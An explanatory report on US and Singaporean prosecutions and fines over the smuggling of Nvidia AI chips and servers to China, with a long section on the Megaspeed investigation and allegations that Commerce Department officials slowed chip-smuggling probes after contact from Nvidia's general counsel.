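Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California. In August 2025, the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* announced their arrest for allegedly exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. The case was then at the complaint stage. Prosecutors allege that ALX sent at least 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, but that its payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. OEE investigated with the FBI. One of its leads came from an end-use check in which an Export Control Officer in Singapore could not find the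 supposed buyer of a $28 million order at its stated address.

In November 2025 a grand jury in Florida indicted four people over chip exports to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors say their front company, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal despite its name. According to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), the company allegedly received $3.89 million in transfers from China and exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. BIS investigated alongside Homeland Security Investigations and the Pentagon's criminal investigators.

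United States v. Liaw, the Super Micro case, is much larger. Prosecutors allege that three men sold servers through a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China in unmarked boxes. The three are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, the former general manager of its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Dennis says that the intermediary bought $2.5 billion worth of servers and forwarded $510 million worth to China.

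BIS, whose agents helped lead the investigation, was also a target of the alleged deception. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises. Prosecutors say these were non-working dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), a recording from 18 December 2025 shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the day before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

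Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported in October. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. His testimony could matter a great deal in the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Chang is still at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

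On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, on a three-count indictment over more than $300 million of servers. He allegedly shipped them to Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork and then on to China. Dennis reports that $176 million moved through wire transfers. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Prosecutors would not have to prove a sale to the government to convict him of an unlicensed export. In the public account of the investigation, the FBI had the lead role, and OEE and the Pentagon's investigators supported it. Lui is awaiting trial.

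On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes reviewed five prosecutions with 14 defendants. It mentioned guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but did not mention any prison sentences.

Most of these schemes put a legitimate-looking company between the American seller and the Chinese buyer, and named a user in a country where the chips then needed no licence. In one case, the Department of Justice alleges that three people used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips. Hong Kong more often appears as the source of the money or the last stop before the mainland. Payments are especially useful to investigators because a smuggler who invents a Malaysian customer still has to be paid by the real one. Gatekeeper shows that a network could do much of its work in New Jersey. These patterns come from schemes that investigators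 found, so more careful smugglers may work differently.

### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore opened its own investigation after an anonymous tip about servers sent to Malaysia. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud. The central allegation is that managers of a local group, Aperia, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that police charged Aperia's chief financial officer in April 2026, then in July added money-laundering charges, charged four companies and barred the disposal of a bungalow worth about S$55 million.

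A fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, appeared in court on 13 November 2026 on 41 charges, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Two companies linked to him allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia, and police say he had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. If each server held eight chips, that would be about 7,300 chips, roughly as many as Hsu agreed to buy from Lenovo. Six companies have now been charged. The first four defendants had not entered pleas by July, and no one has reported a conviction.

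The charges allege that the defendants lied to their suppliers. They do not allege that the defendants broke American export controls or that the servers reached China, which makes the case easier to prove but means that convictions would not establish where the chips ended up. Singapore's authorities have said only that the servers went to Malaysia and that their final destination might be elsewhere. The inquiry has since extended to people connected with Megaspeed.

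### Fines and self-disclosure

Established companies that break the rules usually deal with BIS instead of a criminal court. After OEE finishes investigating, BIS sends the company a proposed charging letter listing the violations. Most companies settle, though they can contest the charges before an administrative law judge.

Many cases begin with a voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation in the hope of a smaller fine. Matthew Axelrod, who headed export enforcement under President Biden, changed the incentives. In June 2022 he ended settlements in which companies neither admitted nor denied the conduct. He also created a fast track to let BIS close minor disclosures within 60 days. In April 2023 he warned companies that BIS would hold it against them if they deliberately chose not to disclose a significant violation. A September 2024 rule wrote much of this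 into the EAR and gave officials more discretion over the size of fines.

Two settlements from 2026 show how much a disclosure may be worth. The German manufacturer Bosch reported that it had sold Huawei about $72.4 million of sensors and software without a licence, and it paid $36.2 million, half the value of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) guidelines usually cap the penalty at half for a disclosed violation that the agency does not consider egregious. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, $252 million for $126 million of shipments. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) credits Bosch with disclosing and cooperating but gives Applied Materials no such credit. The conduct also differed, because Applied Materials had sent chipmaking machines to South Korea for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Disclosure also makes sense only for a company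 that thinks BIS might otherwise find out.

Seagate agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million, the largest fine of recent years, for selling Huawei more than seven million hard disk drives. The sales were worth about $1.1 billion, so Seagate paid a far smaller share of their value than Bosch did. Cadence paid BIS $95 million in 2025 for supplying chip-design tools to Chinese parties linked to military supercomputers, and agreed to plead guilty in a parallel criminal case. BIS ranks the Applied Materials penalty as its second highest, a ranking that evidently leaves out the $1 billion that the Chinese company ZTE paid in 2018 after breaking an earlier settlement over sales to Iran.

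BIS's biggest recent fines concern disk drives, design software and manufacturing equipment, and none is for smuggled AI chips. Large manufacturers have money, detailed records and a strong interest in keeping their export privileges, while the companies in the smuggling cases often have none of these. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, described Hao Global as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". The government can seize smugglers' goods and cash instead. It seized $50 million in Operation Gatekeeper, which is more than Bosch's fine.

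The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could become the first company to pay a large fine over AI chips, although it allegedly made them for a disguised customer rather than smuggling finished ones. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, apparently ordered through Sophgo, a Chinese design company. The EAR can apply because TSMC's factories use American equipment. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. TSMC says that it obeys the law and has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. BIS had not announced a settlement with the company by mid-November 2026.

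## Staff, money and political control over investigations

BIS's annual budget is less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion at stake in the Super Micro case. Congress gave the bureau $191 million for fiscal 2024 and held it at that level in 2025. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for $303 million and Congress appropriated $235 million, 23 per cent more than in 2025.

OEE gets only part of this money, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has taken on more work outside export control. BIS reports that it has launched more tariff investigations under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act than under any previous administration. It is also implementing a rule against foreign adversaries' technology in connected cars.

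During the Biden years, officials usually said OEE had about 150 special agents to cover every kind of controlled export. In its annual report, the bureau promises a "major ramp-up in Export Enforcement personnel" in 2026 but gives no figures for hires, departures or vacancies. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler's plan to increase the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65 is a request for fiscal 2027, so most of those posts may not exist yet. Even after a post is funded, a new agent needs a background check, months of training and some experience of export cases before becoming effective.

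Departures can cancel out hiring. The administration froze most federal hiring in January 2025 and offered employees pay to resign. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) cites former Commerce officials who describe "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Secretary Howard Lutnick and allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

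### What the critics propose

Outside critics agree that BIS is too weak for the job but disagree about what it lacks most. In 2022 Gregory Allen, Emily Benson and William Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies blamed outdated technology. They wanted Congress to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on modern databases and analysis tools, so that staff could connect shipments, companies and owners without searching for each by hand. The Inspector General later found that specialists were still tracking results in spreadsheets, which supports their argument about technology.

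Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, put more emphasis on staffing. They pointed out that a single Export Control Officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region most known smuggling routes run through. They proposed a larger budget, rewards for whistleblowers and a way to verify where chips are. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne had published a detailed design for such location checks in 2024 with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank.

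In a 2023 review focused on licensing, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, under Chairman Michael McCaul, argued that BIS approved too many sales to China and trusted end-use checks that Chinese officials could obstruct. BIS has since become much stricter with listed companies. It says it granted them 16 new licences in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under President Biden. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say Kessler pressed staff to approve sales of the chip faster.

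The House select committee on China called for tighter chip controls and stronger enforcement in an April 2025 report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, and the current Foreign Affairs chairman, Brian Mast, questioned Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel in December 2026. They said afterwards that there were "real questions" about whether the company had basic systems for complying with export controls, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Both chairmen are Republicans, so some of the pressure on Commerce comes from the president's own party.

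### The administration's figures

In response, the administration points to its enforcement results. BIS reports about $324 million in penalties in calendar 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and 162 indictments, up from 112. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 that prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under President Trump.

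The penalties consist of $108 million in administrative fines and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. Cadence paid $95 million of the administrative fines in a settlement. Without it, administrative fines in 2025 would have totaled about $13 million, not far above the previous year's $10 million. Cadence may also account for much of the criminal total, since the Justice Department put the company's criminal penalties at nearly $118 million before crediting payments between its two settlements.

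The departments describe an "eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration", but they compare only with 2024. In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million, almost three times its total administrative penalties for 2025. The administration has a stronger case for 2026, when settlements with Applied Materials and Bosch brought in about $288 million. None of these fines was for smuggling AI chips.

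The 45 per cent rise in indictments is substantial, and one big case cannot distort this count so easily. But the count covers everything OEE investigates, and some of the 2025 indictments must have come from investigations that began under Biden.

Only the figure of 17 defendants is specific to chips. It covers people charged over nearly two years, whether or not they were convicted, and the departments give no comparable figure for the previous administration. It shows that prosecutors have brought chip cases steadily, but not how many they could have brought, which is the issue in the dispute over Megaspeed.

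### Megaspeed, from 2024 to the Entity List

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that runs data centres and rents out computing power. According to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, almost twice the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment. US officials suspected that some of the chips were going to China.

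Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. Nvidia knew late that year that the department had carried out post-shipment checks on Megaspeed. The authorities also asked for records at about that time, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025 investigators made a much broader request for records of Nvidia's direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

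In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. She left the company that August. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which the Chinese government denies. She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has acknowledged that he had a relationship with her.

Commerce and Justice also say that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. But Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators in a sworn interview on 2 December 2026 that he ordered the block in October 2025, after Megaspeed refused Nvidia's staff full access to a site in Malaysia. Megaspeed said the visitors could not open crates because the Malaysian government was inspecting the site. Teter said Nvidia had never given the government the June date and suggested that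 officials might have "read it in the reporting". If October is right, Megaspeed stayed off the list for about four months after American agents visited its premises.

The trade records continue past both dates, but Nvidia may still have followed its own list, because a customer can buy servers containing Nvidia chips from other manufacturers. Teter accepted that Nvidia should not supply a manufacturer if Nvidia knows the chips will go to a cloud company that is diverting them.

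According to the joint statement, the Justice Department "took the lead role in the criminal investigation" after the June check, but the statement doesn't give a date. The New York Times reported that Commerce's work stopped suddenly in late 2025, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). The newspaper had already revealed the investigation in October, according to *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025).

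More than a year passed before BIS restricted Megaspeed. On 23 November 2026 it added the company and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. BIS did not need such a finding to list the companies. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

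Investigations in Singapore and the United States were still open the day after the listing, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). No charges against Megaspeed had been reported. The company denies wrongdoing and says its business complies with US export controls.

### Nvidia's contact with Commerce

No one disputes that Teter contacted the Commerce Department about the case in 2025. Nvidia says this was to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal transshipment. In the December interview, Teter said the conversations with BIS and Megaspeed began after senior Nvidia executives, as Teter understood it, asked for an explanation of what was going on. A senior executive had told Teter about a meeting, attended by Jensen Huang, on a Singaporean investigation into Alice Huang.

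Accounts of what followed inside Commerce come largely from unnamed officials. Teter called Kessler, a political appointee, and some weeks later the investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. YAC News, which drew on other outlets' reporting, also describes an order not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department. It notes that the timing does not prove that the call led to the instruction, or that the instruction changed any decision in the case. Commerce has not said who issued the instruction.

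The agents needed Nvidia's sales records, and the instruction required them to go through Kessler, a political appointee, to get further help from the company. Kessler also oversaw the licensing of Nvidia's sales to China. A single channel for contact with a large company can still be sensible, since it stops different agents from giving conflicting answers.

In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents, saying that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the New York Times's account that the agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails to Kessler. According to a Commerce official cited in that account, Kessler told them to continue to follow the rules strictly in handling the case. Some officials nevertheless thought that Kessler's dealings with Nvidia had broken procedure and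 might taint the case.

Justice then asked Commerce to pause its inquiry, and took over. The people who spoke to the New York Times said this was done to protect the investigation from any suggestion of undue influence, and that it continued under prosecutors. The joint statement describes the transfer as the normal next step after a successful inspection, and credits "the excellent work of the Department of Commerce". It does not mention Teter's email, the pause or any concern about procedure. In both accounts, Commerce found the case and Justice now leads it. The departments could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing the date of the pause and the reason for it.

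More money would not obviously have prevented any of this. BIS spotted Megaspeed without outside help, and its agents questioned the company's chief executive within about a year of the first purchases in the trade records. The reported problems began later, when the case reached senior officials.

### The wider claim of interference

The broadest allegation came on 3 December 2026, when CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that Commerce investigators had turned to the FBI because their department was obstructing them. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the report as saying that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water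 as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026) reports that Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false".

Court records show that OEE agents still worked on chip cases that year, in Operation Gatekeeper, the ALX Solutions case and the Super Micro investigation. Those cases suggest there was no general order to leave Nvidia's chips alone, but they do not rule out the narrower complaint that managers let many other leads drop or grew cautious when a case came close to Nvidia itself. The FBI's lead role in the Lui case is consistent with the claim that agents took their work elsewhere, but the FBI leads plenty of export cases for ordinary reasons.

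The former officials may know of cases that never became public, but they may also resent the managers they worked for. Current employees have good reason not to give their names. A count of chip investigations opened, closed and transferred each year would test the claim far better than the penalty totals do, but the annual report does not include one.

Named officials have also criticized the delay in listing Megaspeed. Before the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had not yet acted. Afterwards, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts said the department still had to explain "why this took so long", as The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. Other press accounts say that several departments had supported the listing for months. Commerce chairs the committee that decides on listings,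 so other departments' support would not help much if nobody called a vote.

Commerce might have delayed listing Megaspeed for reasons unconnected with Nvidia. Prosecutors sometimes ask other agencies to hold back while they gather evidence, because a listing warns the target. BIS had also added nobody to the list since October 2025. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration was holding back listings of DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If Megaspeed's listing was delayed for the same reason, the delay was part of a diplomatic decision rather than a favour to Nvidia, but it was still a political limit on enforcement. BIS listed Megaspeed about two weeks after the affair became front-page news, which suggests that publicity had some effect.

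### Nvidia's defence

Bessent also asked whether Nvidia had known its customer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026) reports that Teter told the House committees that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had raised concerns when Nvidia vetted it. BIS did not publish its list of warning signs for AI chips until May 2025, after Megaspeed had begun buying. However, the general duty to resolve red flags was much older, and a company with no revenue would need outside funding to buy billions of dollars of servers.

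Teter was more guarded than Jensen Huang about whether Megaspeed had diverted chips. He told the committees that Nvidia had not physically verified every processor at Megaspeed and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion. Huang said he learned of the block on sales "quite a bit later", while Teter recalled telling him "right away". Nvidia has since formed a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls.

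In November, Democrats in Congress opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence over the Commerce investigation. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December 2026.
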